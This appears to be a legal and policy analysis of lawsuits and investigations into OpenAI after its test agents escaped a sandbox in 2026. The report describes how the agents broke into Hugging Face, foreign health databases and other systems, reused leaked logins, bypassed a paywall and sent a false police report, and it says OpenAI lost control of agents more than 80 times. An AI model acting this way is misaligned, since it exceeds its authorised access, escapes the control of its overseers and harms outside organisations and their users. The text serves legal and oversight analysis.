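In its complaint, the state describes similar attacks beyond Hugging Face, on databases of code that other software depends on, informational websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. It also says that swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

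According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The 80 cases may not all have been break-ins, because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent reaching a website it should not have reached to an attack on the scale of July's. So OpenAI may have lost control dozens of times and still have been right when it said in October that nothing else came close to the Hugging Face incident. But in September it had promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, so it will have to explain why it kept so many to itself.

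California says it cannot describe the incidents more fully because OpenAI has obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which describe selected incidents in general terms. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

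The state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it believes them to be true but may lack direct proof. This limits how much weight the complaint carries as evidence. The state can try to get proof through the lawsuit, which lets each side demand documents and question witnesses.

If it wins, California wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices
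- order it to abate, or remove, the public nuisance
- impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law
- make it return money or property that it obtained improperly
- make it surrender any profits from the violations

The first two orders could matter most to a company of OpenAI's size, since they might put a judge in charge of how it tests its models. The complaint's opening does not specify what safeguards would be enough. Judge Tjoflat objected to the LabMD order on the grounds that nobody can enforce a command to be reasonable. That objection could come up again here, although his ruling does not bind a California court.

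At a press conference Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and said, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." He blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety.

### OpenAI's answer to California

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company said that since July it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

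That last statement contradicts the complaint. Both sides could still be describing the same exchange, since a company may answer questions willingly while withholding the documents investigators want most. A judge could settle the matter by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

OpenAI's point that the problem is industry-wide has support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is common practice, OpenAI could argue that its methods were no worse than its rivals'. But a whole industry can have poor safeguards, and the cost-benefit test from the Wyndham case weighs the cost of stronger protection against the harm it would have prevented,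 regardless of what competitors were doing.

A few days before California sued, four nonprofits filed an industry-wide case in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The plaintiffs are private parties, not regulators, and they seek court orders rather than penalties.

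Their complaint lists incidents beyond Hugging Face. It says that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The news reports it cites attribute the first two to OpenAI's models and the last two to Anthropic's. The incidents vary in seriousness, and a false tip to the police is not a data security failure in the usual sense, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to one company.

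Government enforcement has been less even across companies. The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic, but every state lawsuit over agent incidents described here names OpenAI. The scale of the Hugging Face attack probably justifies the states starting with OpenAI.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, told a press conference in Chicago that her state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents." She said her office was looking at whether someone was committing ongoing violations of Arizona law.

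Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, but said her office had been in contact with banks in Arizona. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Therefore, there is no public evidence yet of which agents entered which banks, what they did there or whether customers lost anything. The criminal investigation may not lead to charges.

Reuters reported in October that major US banks had already been blocking outside companies' agents from operating in customers' accounts and making transactions. Those agents, like the email assistant, act with the customer's permission, so blocking them would not necessarily stop an agent that breaks in.

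Arizona filed a consumer protection lawsuit against OpenAI in October and could also prosecute the company. A prosecution would be harder because the state would normally have to prove intent. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier escapes, but evidence of this would help prosecutors only if it related to the banks or showed that employees knew what the agents were likely to do.

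### Undecided questions

The cases are too new for a court to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. California's suit was less than three weeks old at the beginning of December, and a defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond. The October suits were still pending when California filed. The following questions remain open:

- whether a company treats the public unfairly when its agents escape from an internal test and harm another business
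- whether OpenAI's statements about monitoring and sandboxes were false, and whether they mattered to consumers
- whether testing AI models can be a public nuisance
- how far a company is responsible for an attack that none of its employees ordered
- how many violations the July intrusion would amount to
- whether OpenAI has given California everything that the subpoenas require

The subpoena dispute might produce the first useful ruling, because a judge could decide it without settling the larger questions. If the state wins, it could learn what happened in the incidents that OpenAI has not disclosed.

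## Does consumer protection law reach harm to outsiders and failures in internal tests?

Consumer protection law clearly applies when a company sells an AI product that harms its users. It is much less certain that the law applies to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them, and Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer. To call the test itself an unfair practice, a regulator would usually have to show that conduct in trade or commerce substantially injured consumers. The states suing OpenAI are also trying arguments that avoid some of those requirements.

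### A product that harms its own users

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is about a product on sale. The state alleges in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also alleges that advertisements showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without disclosing that it can make mistakes. Altman had promoted one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida contrasts this with a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. The study tested several chatbots, and only on news, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's advice on farming.

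Florida's case fits an ordinary reading of consumer protection law because it concerns a seller and its customers. ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, some of them paying, and Florida says that OpenAI's advertising misled these users and that its product hurt some of them. Texas has brought a similar case, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported. The states will have to prove that ChatGPT caused these injuries, which are of a newer kind than the stolen card numbers in the Wyndham case.

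The email assistant would belong in this category too, because if it spent money without asking, or forwarded bank statements on instructions in a stranger's email, the victims would be the people who had signed up for it.

### Three lawyers on the Hugging Face case

At the end of August 2026, before any state had sued over the intrusion, MLex asked three lawyers whether state consumer protection laws could apply to it. Alan Raul called applying them to a noncommercial internal test a "stretch". He said a creative lawyer might make the argument, but a wise judge would reject it.

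Vivian Dong thought a false-advertising case over OpenAI's safety claims was promising. Daniel Wilf-Townsend stressed that it matters who sues, because some UDAP laws limit what private individuals can do, while an attorney general can challenge a broad pattern of conduct without tying the case to a specific consumer. He also warned against treating these laws as a substitute for AI-specific legislation.

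Raul and Dong could both be right, because he was mainly discussing whether the test itself broke the law, while she was discussing whether OpenAI told the truth about how it tests. A judge could dismiss a claim about the test but allow one about OpenAI's statements, much as Judge Donato did with the two kinds of charge against D-Link.

### Can Hugging Face be a "consumer"?

Under Section 5, an unfair practice must injure consumers, but the FTC Act does not define "consumer." Hugging Face is a business, but that is probably not the main obstacle. The FTC has long protected small firms, including those Air AI allegedly misled. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois let the agency pursue IFC Credit, a finance company collecting on equipment leases signed by small businesses and religious organizations. The court rejected IFC's argument that such customers were not consumers.

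States define "consumer" differently. The Texas statute includes businesses but excludes those with assets of $25 million or more, which probably excludes Hugging Face. That definition mainly restricts private lawsuits, as Wilf-Townsend's point would suggest. The Texas attorney general can sue over a deceptive practice without being a consumer or representing a particular one.

A bigger problem is that Hugging Face's injury did not come from buying anything from OpenAI. The most helpful ruling for a regulator is the Ninth Circuit's 2010 decision against Neovi, whose Qchex website let people create and send checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Thieves used it to draw checks on strangers' accounts. Many of the victims had never dealt with Qchex, but the court held that Neovi had caused them substantial injury and had acted unfairly. The FTC took a similar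 view of harm to people who visited websites hosted by GoDaddy.

In both of those cases, however, a company sold the public a service that harmed members of the public. Neither precedent covers an internal test that harms another technology company, and such a test is further from the usual consumer case. A regulator might have a stronger case if it presented Hugging Face's users as the injured consumers, since they had entrusted their data and access tokens to the platform.

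### Is an internal test "trade or commerce"?

Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", a phrase Congress adopted in 1975 to replace the narrower "in commerce". A test that sends hundreds of agents into another company's servers affects commerce in the ordinary sense of those words, so Raul's objection is weaker against the FTC than against some states.

Many state laws define trade or commerce by listing activities such as advertising, selling and distributing. The Massachusetts definition has such a list but also includes any trade or commerce "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this commonwealth." Courts in some states have read the term more narrowly. In 2009 the Washington Supreme Court rejected a consumer protection claim by a patient whose dentist had used cow bone in a graft against her wishes, partly because the choice of material was not part of the "entrepreneurial"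 side of the practice, such as billing or attracting patients. OpenAI could argue that deciding how to test a model is likewise a technical judgment.

A state could reply that careless security is nearly always internal to the company. The FTC could object to Wyndham's missing firewalls even though no guest had bought them. The comparison is limited, because those firewalls would have protected Wyndham's own guests, while OpenAI's sandbox was protecting outsiders.

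A better reply is that testing is part of making something to sell. If a carmaker's prototype hit a pedestrian during a road test, few people would say the test was unrelated to the company's business. The pedestrian would normally sue for negligence, though, and would have little reason to call the accident an unfair trade practice.

The test may also have partly involved a commercial product, which would be less favorable to OpenAI than a test of only an unreleased model. The August letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent to the company describes an agent that ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called "even more capable". This wording implies that Sol was already on the market. For the test, however, OpenAI had turned off the filters it normally uses to stop hacking. The letter relies on public reporting, so the states would still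 have to prove which model did what.

### Was the injury substantial?

Raul also doubted that the damage was large enough. He saw nothing "obviously significant" beyond the time Hugging Face spent investigating and repairing its systems. Ian Reynolds, the company's AI policy manager, supported that view at a panel in Washington on August 24, saying, "No datasets, models or other user records were read." His statement seems to conflict with the earlier account that the agents accessed five customer datasets. He may have meant that the agents gained access to the data without reading it, or he may have been referring to records other than those five. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) refers in its title to a "massive" data breach. It should be possible to tell from the server logs which description is more accurate.

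If nobody read personal records, a regulator would have to identify another injury. In Neovi's case, the Ninth Circuit counted the time and trouble it took victims to get their money back, even where banks eventually repaid them. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. If 100,000 users did so, each took ten minutes, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the lost time would be worth about $333,000.

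100,000 × (10/60) × $20 ≈ $333,000

These figures are invented, and many people ignore such advice, but the example shows how a small burden on many users could add up to a substantial injury. Hugging Face's own costs could be larger, but they would count under the federal test only if a court accepted the company as a consumer.

The federal test also covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury. The FTC failed to meet that standard against D-Link because it could point only to possible harm. The states have better evidence about OpenAI, whose agents entered other companies' systems. According to the August letter, one agent found four logins online and used them to get into four other services. But OpenAI could say that anyone who leaves a password in public could reasonably have avoided the harm. That argument does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which used a previously unknown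 software flaw.

The strongest evidence of injury may come from lesser-known incidents. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office mentions unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The Platkin LLP complaint against five AI companies cites an Australian example. Since 2006 the FTC Act has expressly covered practices that injure people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. The FTC would still face the question, left open in the LabMD case, of whether exposing health records is a substantial injury when nobody misuses them.

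A court would then have to weigh the benefits of the testing. A developer that never measures how well its models can hack will not know what it is about to release, and leaving the usual filters on would make the measurement less accurate. But the test would have worked just as well in a secure sandbox. An unfairness charge would be stronger if it targeted the failure to check the sandbox than if it targeted the decision to run such tests. The pause that the attorneys general requested in August would be much easier to justify under the cost-benefit test than a permanent ban.

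### Deception through safety statements

Dong's approach avoids most of these difficulties, because a deception case requires a misleading claim that matters to consumers but not an injury. The commerce requirement is also easier to meet, because OpenAI made its claims to the public while selling ChatGPT. The October suits use this approach. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Arizona, for example, alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacking incidents. California makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's assurances on monitoring and sandboxes.

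One difficulty is that these statements were not ordinary advertisements. Dong acknowledged that false-advertising claims traditionally concern television and newspaper ads, but argued that OpenAI had made safety part of its brand. In a relevant precedent from 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that a private citizen could sue Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions in its overseas factories. The court treated them as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. The people allegedly mistreated were factory workers, not customers, so the case also involved alleged harm to outsiders. Nike settled in 2003, before any court decided whether its statements were false.

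The states still have to show that the claims mattered to consumers. A parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT might care a lot about how it handles conversations about self-harm and little about the sandbox used for hacking tests. The FTC presumes that express safety claims are material, but OpenAI would argue that the presumption should not cover research practices that do not affect the product. A company choosing an AI agent for its own network would have more reason to care about the sandbox, because an agent that escapes its limits in a test might do the same there.

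Specific promises will again be easier to test than general ones. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of OpenAI's computing power to safety research. A court could check that pledge against the company's records, while a statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

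OpenAI can also point out that it warned people. California itself says the company has talked about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the Platkin complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." A customer who heard such warnings would find it harder to claim they thought the technology was harmless. But the warnings are also evidence that OpenAI could foresee an attack, which would help the states with an unfairness claim. A general warning about AI also does not excuse a false statement about a particular sandbox.

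A deception ruling might do little to protect other outsiders from harm. A court could order OpenAI to stop making false claims about its testing, and the company could comply by saying less. To require a better sandbox, the states would need either an order that goes beyond correcting the statements or a legal claim against the testing itself.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a practice has to meet only one of those three descriptions. The statute does not require the attorney general to identify a consumer who lost money. The phrase "business act or practice" also fits OpenAI's testing more naturally than "trade or commerce" does.

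Since voters amended the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The four nonprofits suing the AI companies must do the same. They may rely on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to Aetna's policy. Dong works at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which is among the nonprofits' lawyers, so their lawsuit will partly test whether her optimism about these laws is justified.

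California uses the "unlawful" branch of its Unfair Competition Law, which treats violations of other laws as unfair competition, against harms far removed from ordinary consumer purchases. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General and San Francisco's city attorney allege that the defendants violated the Civil Code, and therefore the Unfair Competition Law, by distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns. The danger is to public safety, and people other than the defendants' users are also at risk.

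The most obvious law to borrow against OpenAI is California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing computer systems without permission. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an AI assistant is a tool and only a person can access a computer. Under that reasoning, OpenAI itself would have entered Hugging Face's servers. However, OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. California alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier escapes. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to knowing access, and it probably does not if OpenAI merely missed the escapes.

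Under the "unfair" branch, the state does not need to show that a practice broke another law. California's appeals courts have used at least three tests for unfairness in consumer cases, and the state's Supreme Court has not chosen among them. Some courts weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice. Others require the state to connect the practice to a public policy found in a specific law. A third group applies the federal test from Section 5, which would raise the same disputes over consumers and substantial injury.

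California would have its strongest case under the first test, where a judge could weigh the harm to Hugging Face and other outsiders against the savings from a weaker sandbox. A claim under the second test might also succeed, because the computer crime statute expresses a policy against unauthorized access even if OpenAI lacked the knowledge needed to violate it.

### Public nuisance

Governments have traditionally used public nuisance law, which protects rights the public shares, against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. A nuisance claim doesn't require a consumer or a sale. Raul and Dong both told MLex that states might try it for autonomous hacking. California, Florida and Arkansas have included nuisance claims in their suits. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists nuisance among Florida's ten counts, alongside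 negligence and strict liability, but that suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users.

The largest modern test of the doctrine came from the opioid epidemic. States and thousands of local governments argued that drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies had created a nuisance by flooding communities with painkillers. Settlements of those and related claims have exceeded $50 billion in total, but the courts that ruled on the theory disagreed:

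- **Oklahoma.** In 2021 the state's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Selling a product rarely violates a right the public shares, a manufacturer usually loses control of it after the sale, and liability could last forever.
- **Ohio.** A federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties about $650 million after a jury found them liable. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims.
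- **California.** In 2021 a state judge in Orange County ruled for four drugmakers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. A federal judge in San Francisco, applying the same state's law, held Walgreens liable in 2022 for filling suspicious prescriptions without adequate checks. Walgreens later settled for almost $230 million.

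The Oklahoma court's concern about control applies less to the Hugging Face case. Johnson & Johnson could not stop a patient from misusing a pill it had sold months earlier, but OpenAI ran the agents on its own research systems and could in principle have shut them down. In that respect the intrusion is closer to the old nuisance cases, in which something dangerous escaped from the defendant's property. Ohio's objection is also weaker here, because a product liability law has little bearing on a test in which nobody sold anything. ChatGPT's alleged effects on teenagers are more like the opioid cases, although OpenAI has more control over a chatbot on its servers than a drugmaker has over pills it has sold.

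The requirement of a public right is harder to satisfy. An attack on one company looks like an injury to that company, for which it could sue. California answers that anyone who relies on a connected computer is at risk. That argument depends on evidence of a continuing danger, because a frightening event that is over does not interfere with anyone's rights now. This is also why Raul, who thought the intrusion had done little damage, doubted that it was the best test of the nuisance theory.

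California's lead paint litigation is a somewhat encouraging precedent for the state. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The danger was spread over many houses, and the companies no longer controlled the paint. The court limited the remedy to older homes, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Knowledge was central to the case, so California will need documents showing that OpenAI understood that its sandbox could fail. General awareness that AI is risky would probably not be enough.

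### What the complaints answer

Raul gave his interview before the states filed their complaints, which address his objection about commerce better than his objection about damage. The states base a deception claim on what OpenAI told the public in the course of selling ChatGPT, so they do not need a judge to agree that the test itself was trade or commerce. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note. That count could lead to a more direct ruling on whether a UDAP law covers internal tests.

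Arkansas is not relying on consumer protection law alone, and has also sued for negligence and defective design. Negligence suits an escaped agent quite well, but defective design is an odd fit for a model that had not reached the market. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state also wants a pause on advanced model testing. A successful negligence or nuisance claim would support such an order better than a claim about ChatGPT's advertising, because a judge could fix false advertising without stopping any tests.

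The complaints are a weaker answer to Raul's point about damage. California added more incidents, including the more than 80 times OpenAI admitted losing control of agents, which makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a one-time accident. But the state has not said how many of those cases reached an outsider or how much harm they caused. Under the federal unfairness test, 80 harmless escapes would matter less than one that drained a bank account. They could matter more in a nuisance claim, as evidence that the danger is continuing.

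California says it cannot fill the gap because OpenAI has withheld the details. This lends support to Wilf-Townsend's warning to MLex that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident, "not after the fact." An attorney general using a general consumer law learns what happened through subpoenas. In this case, they came more than a month after the intrusion and, by California's account, have still not produced a full list.

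## How strong are the penalties, and how fast do they arrive?

A company whose AI agent fails because of weak security will usually pay the FTC nothing the first time, and may pay a state a few dollars for each person affected. Recent security cases took about two to five and a half years to reach a final order or settlement. Penalties become large mainly when a company violates an order it has already accepted, or when a state can count hundreds of thousands of violations.

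### What the FTC can obtain

For decades the FTC sued directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes injunctions, and judges regularly ordered refunds for consumers as well. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in April 2021, in a case against AMG Capital Management, a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Breyer reasoned that an injunction stops conduct and does not repay anyone, and that Congress was unlikely to have created a separate, more limited route to refunds if section 13(b) already allowed them.

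The remaining route is slow. As the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, the agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative process, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." Lying about an email assistant's safeguards might meet that standard, but merely testing the assistant badly probably would not.

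To demand refunds, the FTC generally has to start proceedings within three years of the violation. It announced its cases against Illuminate and Illusory more than three years after the breaches, so it may have been too late to demand refunds for the breaches themselves unless the companies had agreed to extend the deadline. Illusory agreed to return the money it had recovered. The FTC can accept such a payment in a settlement even if it has no power to force one.

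A company can be fined for breaking an existing order, or a rule or statute that carries penalties. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The figure usually rises each January, but there was no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to a June notice from another agency in the Federal Register (2026). Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored one clause of its order for a year could owe up to $19.4 million.

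Three companies have paid far more than that for breaking orders. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over an order from 2012, and Twitter agreed to pay $150 million in 2022 over one from 2011. LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection, paid $100 million in 2015, partly because the FTC alleged that it had never set up the security program a 2010 order required. These payments came five to eleven years after the orders.

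The rules that allow fines for a first offense mostly cover subjects other than data security. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists rules on telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels, subscription billing and fake reviews. This is why, in 2025, Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over Prime subscriptions, while GoDaddy paid nothing over breaches that included the records of 1.2 million customers.

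Congress also lets the FTC fine a first offender that knowingly does something the commissioners have already found unfair or deceptive in a case against someone else. But the earlier finding must come from a contested case, not a consent order. Nearly all of the FTC's security cases ended in consent orders, and the Eleventh Circuit struck down the contested order against LabMD.

### Deleting data and models

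The FTC can also make a company delete what it built with improperly obtained data. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid paid no fine, but it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them. A 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app, also required the deletion of face recognition models trained on users' pictures.

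Having to delete a model could cost an AI developer much more than a fine. Deletion fits best when the training data is the problem, for example if the seller of the email assistant had trained a model on its users' inboxes without permission. It fits an escaped or hijacked agent poorly, because the model may have learned from lawful data. A court would also ask why turning off a feature would not be enough. The FTC has obtained model deletion through settlements, so there is little case law on how far the agency can go.

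### What counts as one violation

States can fine a first offender under their UDAP laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for a willful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty depends on how violations are counted.

The table applies both maximums to figures from the Hugging Face case. Florida has not sued over that intrusion, so its rate appears only for comparison. The million residents in the last row are hypothetical.

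| One violation is | Number | At California's rate | At Florida's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole July intrusion | 1 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Each loss of control OpenAI allegedly admitted | 80 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Each agent in the intrusion | 700 | $1.75 million | $7 million |
| Each resident who saw a misleading safety claim | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

California seeks penalties from two defendants, which could double its penalty figures. The number of violations that would bring penalties into the billions depends on the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If a court rejected that claim and found only that the testing was unfair, the state would need another way to reach a large penalty, perhaps by counting Hugging Face's users.

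California courts have allowed each misleading communication to count as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. The trial judge had chosen half the maximum, and the statute requires judges to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. Florida's breach notification law, by contrast, counts late notice once per breach, however many people were affected, and caps the penalty at $500,000.

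Ordinary settlements fall far below these maximums. Boston Children's Health Physicians and its vendor agreed to pay $2.7 million, or about $3 for each affected resident of New York and Connecticut. National Amusements, a cinema company, agreed to $250,000 in state penalties over a 2022 breach affecting 82,128 employees, after waiting more than a year to tell them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Movie Theater Data Breach Leads to Settlement and Class Action Lawsuits* (2024). That is also about $3 per person. Troutman Pepper Locke found that 12 settlements of $40 million or more accounted for 96% of the money states had collected since 2020, mainly from two large technology companies and a credit reporting agency.

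### From breach to order

| Case | Breach began | Order or settlement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax (states and federal agencies) | Announced September 2017 | July 2019 | 1 year 10 months |
| Boston Children's Health Physicians (two states) | August 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years 2 months |
| 23andMe (42 attorneys general) | May 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
| Illusory Systems (FTC) | August 2022 | December 2025, proposed | 3 years 4 months |
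| Illuminate (three states) | December 2021 | November 2025 | 3 years 10 months |
| Illuminate (FTC) | December 2021 | June 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
| GoDaddy (FTC) | October 2019 | May 2025 | 5 years 7 months |

The Equifax date comes from Quick (2019), *Equifax and the Increasing Role of State Attorneys General*. The breach began some months before the company announced it, so the true interval is longer than the table shows. The seven results come from six well-known matters, so their average would not be representative, and the table omits matters still under investigation.

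Regulators cause only part of the delay. GoDaddy took six months to notice its first intruder, and Illuminate took nearly two years to notify some school districts. The FTC's public comment period and revisions then added about six months to the Illuminate case. Even after the final order in its case, GoDaddy had another 180 days to meet the more specific requirements.

Agents change much faster than these cases move. The Illuminate breach happened eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time the FTC finished its case, AI agents were shopping and running code. The insurance report by Trout and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, tasks would become about 90 times as long in 26 months, the time the pediatric group's case took. Few people would rely on such an exact extrapolation, but even at half that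 speed, the agent covered by an order would be several generations older than the one on sale.

Slow enforcement weakens specific duties more than general ones. An order to limit an agent's access, keep logs and reassess risks every year can still be useful after the model has changed, but an order to fix one weakness in one model probably can't. Delay also makes the facts harder to prove, because the company may have retired the model and deleted its logs. That is one reason the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI, within weeks of the intrusion, to preserve its records.

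The FTC can act faster under Section 13(b), which still allows it to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, but only when a company is breaking the law or is about to. This would work better against an assistant that is still sending users' money to thieves than against an intrusion that ended months ago. The states sued OpenAI three months after the Hugging Face incident, but a lawsuit alone does not force a company to change. OpenAI announced tighter test controls in August, before any state had sued.

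### Staff and money at the FTC

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 71 full-time positions and $17.8 million for the division of privacy and identity protection in fiscal 2026. Those positions are 6% of the agency's total, and the division also covers subjects such as credit reporting. A separate division that enforces existing orders has 59 positions. In fiscal 2025 the agency reviewed compliance in more than 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants.

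The document's 2026 figures are too high because the FTC based them on its 2025 funding. Congress approved $383.6 million for 2026, about 10% less than the document's $425.7 million, and 1,100 positions instead of 1,183, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). If the privacy division shrank in proportion, it would have about 66 people.

More money would not necessarily go to this work. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals justified a larger budget for 2027, and the request leaves the privacy division at 71. Congress may also give the FTC other tasks. In September, the House advanced a bill that would put it at the center of a federal campaign against scams. FedScoop's *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (2026) reported that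 a senior Democrat wondered whether a weakened agency could manage it.

By early 2021, California, Connecticut and New Jersey had invested in dedicated privacy and security units, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Online Retailer Settles with State Attorneys General over Security Incident* (2021). The article predicted that these units would let states finish cases they had previously lacked the resources to pursue.

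### Does enforcement change how firms behave?

The economic argument for penalties is simple. In Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice?*, a company's profit depends on what it spends on preventing breaches:

profit = K − P(e) × cost − e

Here K is a constant, e is the money spent on prevention, P(e) is the probability of a breach at that level of spending, and cost is what a breach costs the company. The company keeps spending until another dollar of prevention saves it only a dollar in expected breach costs. Raising the company's cost from a breach therefore raises spending, but harm to customers or outsiders affects the decision only if someone makes the company pay for it.

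The earlier example of the email assistant shows how weak the incentive can be. The seller had 200,000 users and could build and run a confirmation step for $60,000 a year. A typical settlement, at $3 a user, would cost it $600,000, so the penalty alone would justify the step only if the seller expected at least a 10% chance of such a settlement every year. If the seller would not have to pay for four years and discounted future costs at 10% a year, the settlement would be equivalent to paying about $410,000 now, and the required chance would rise to about 15%. Legal fees, private lawsuits, lost customers and years of outside assessments would strengthen the incentive.

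There is little direct evidence on whether FTC or state enforcement improves security. The available studies mostly measure the effects of breach notification laws, which work partly through publicity.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) examines laws that states passed in different years between 2003 and 2018. It compares the change in breaches after a state passed its law with the change elsewhere over the same period. It finds no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed, even where the law let individuals sue. Identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, but that effect disappeared over the full 15 years. Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may be to blame.

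Buckman and colleagues found a more hopeful result among companies that had already had a breach, using reports from 2005 to 2016. Provisions that made a breach more expensive reduced later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the provision. Both studies could be right, since a company that has had a breach may take penalties more seriously than the average firm. But the researchers assigned each company to the state where its breach occurred, while the laws depend on where the affected people live. They argue that this matters little because most of the organizations were small or local.

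Both studies count breaches that became public, so a law that changes what companies report can appear to change their security. Research on company spending avoids this problem. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that after states passed notification laws, firms were more likely to increase cybersecurity investment and to have a cybersecurity officer. The model predicts this increase in spending, though higher spending doesn't necessarily make firms safer.

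Kesari (2024) studied identity theft reports made to the FTC since 2000 and found that whether breach notification laws work depends on how they are designed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no drop in sales at Home Depot after its breach, so publicity may be a weaker threat than legislators assumed. The FTC brings few cases and hopes that an order against one company, such as GoDaddy, will lead its competitors to improve. None of these studies tests whether that happens, and applying their results to AI agents would be a guess.

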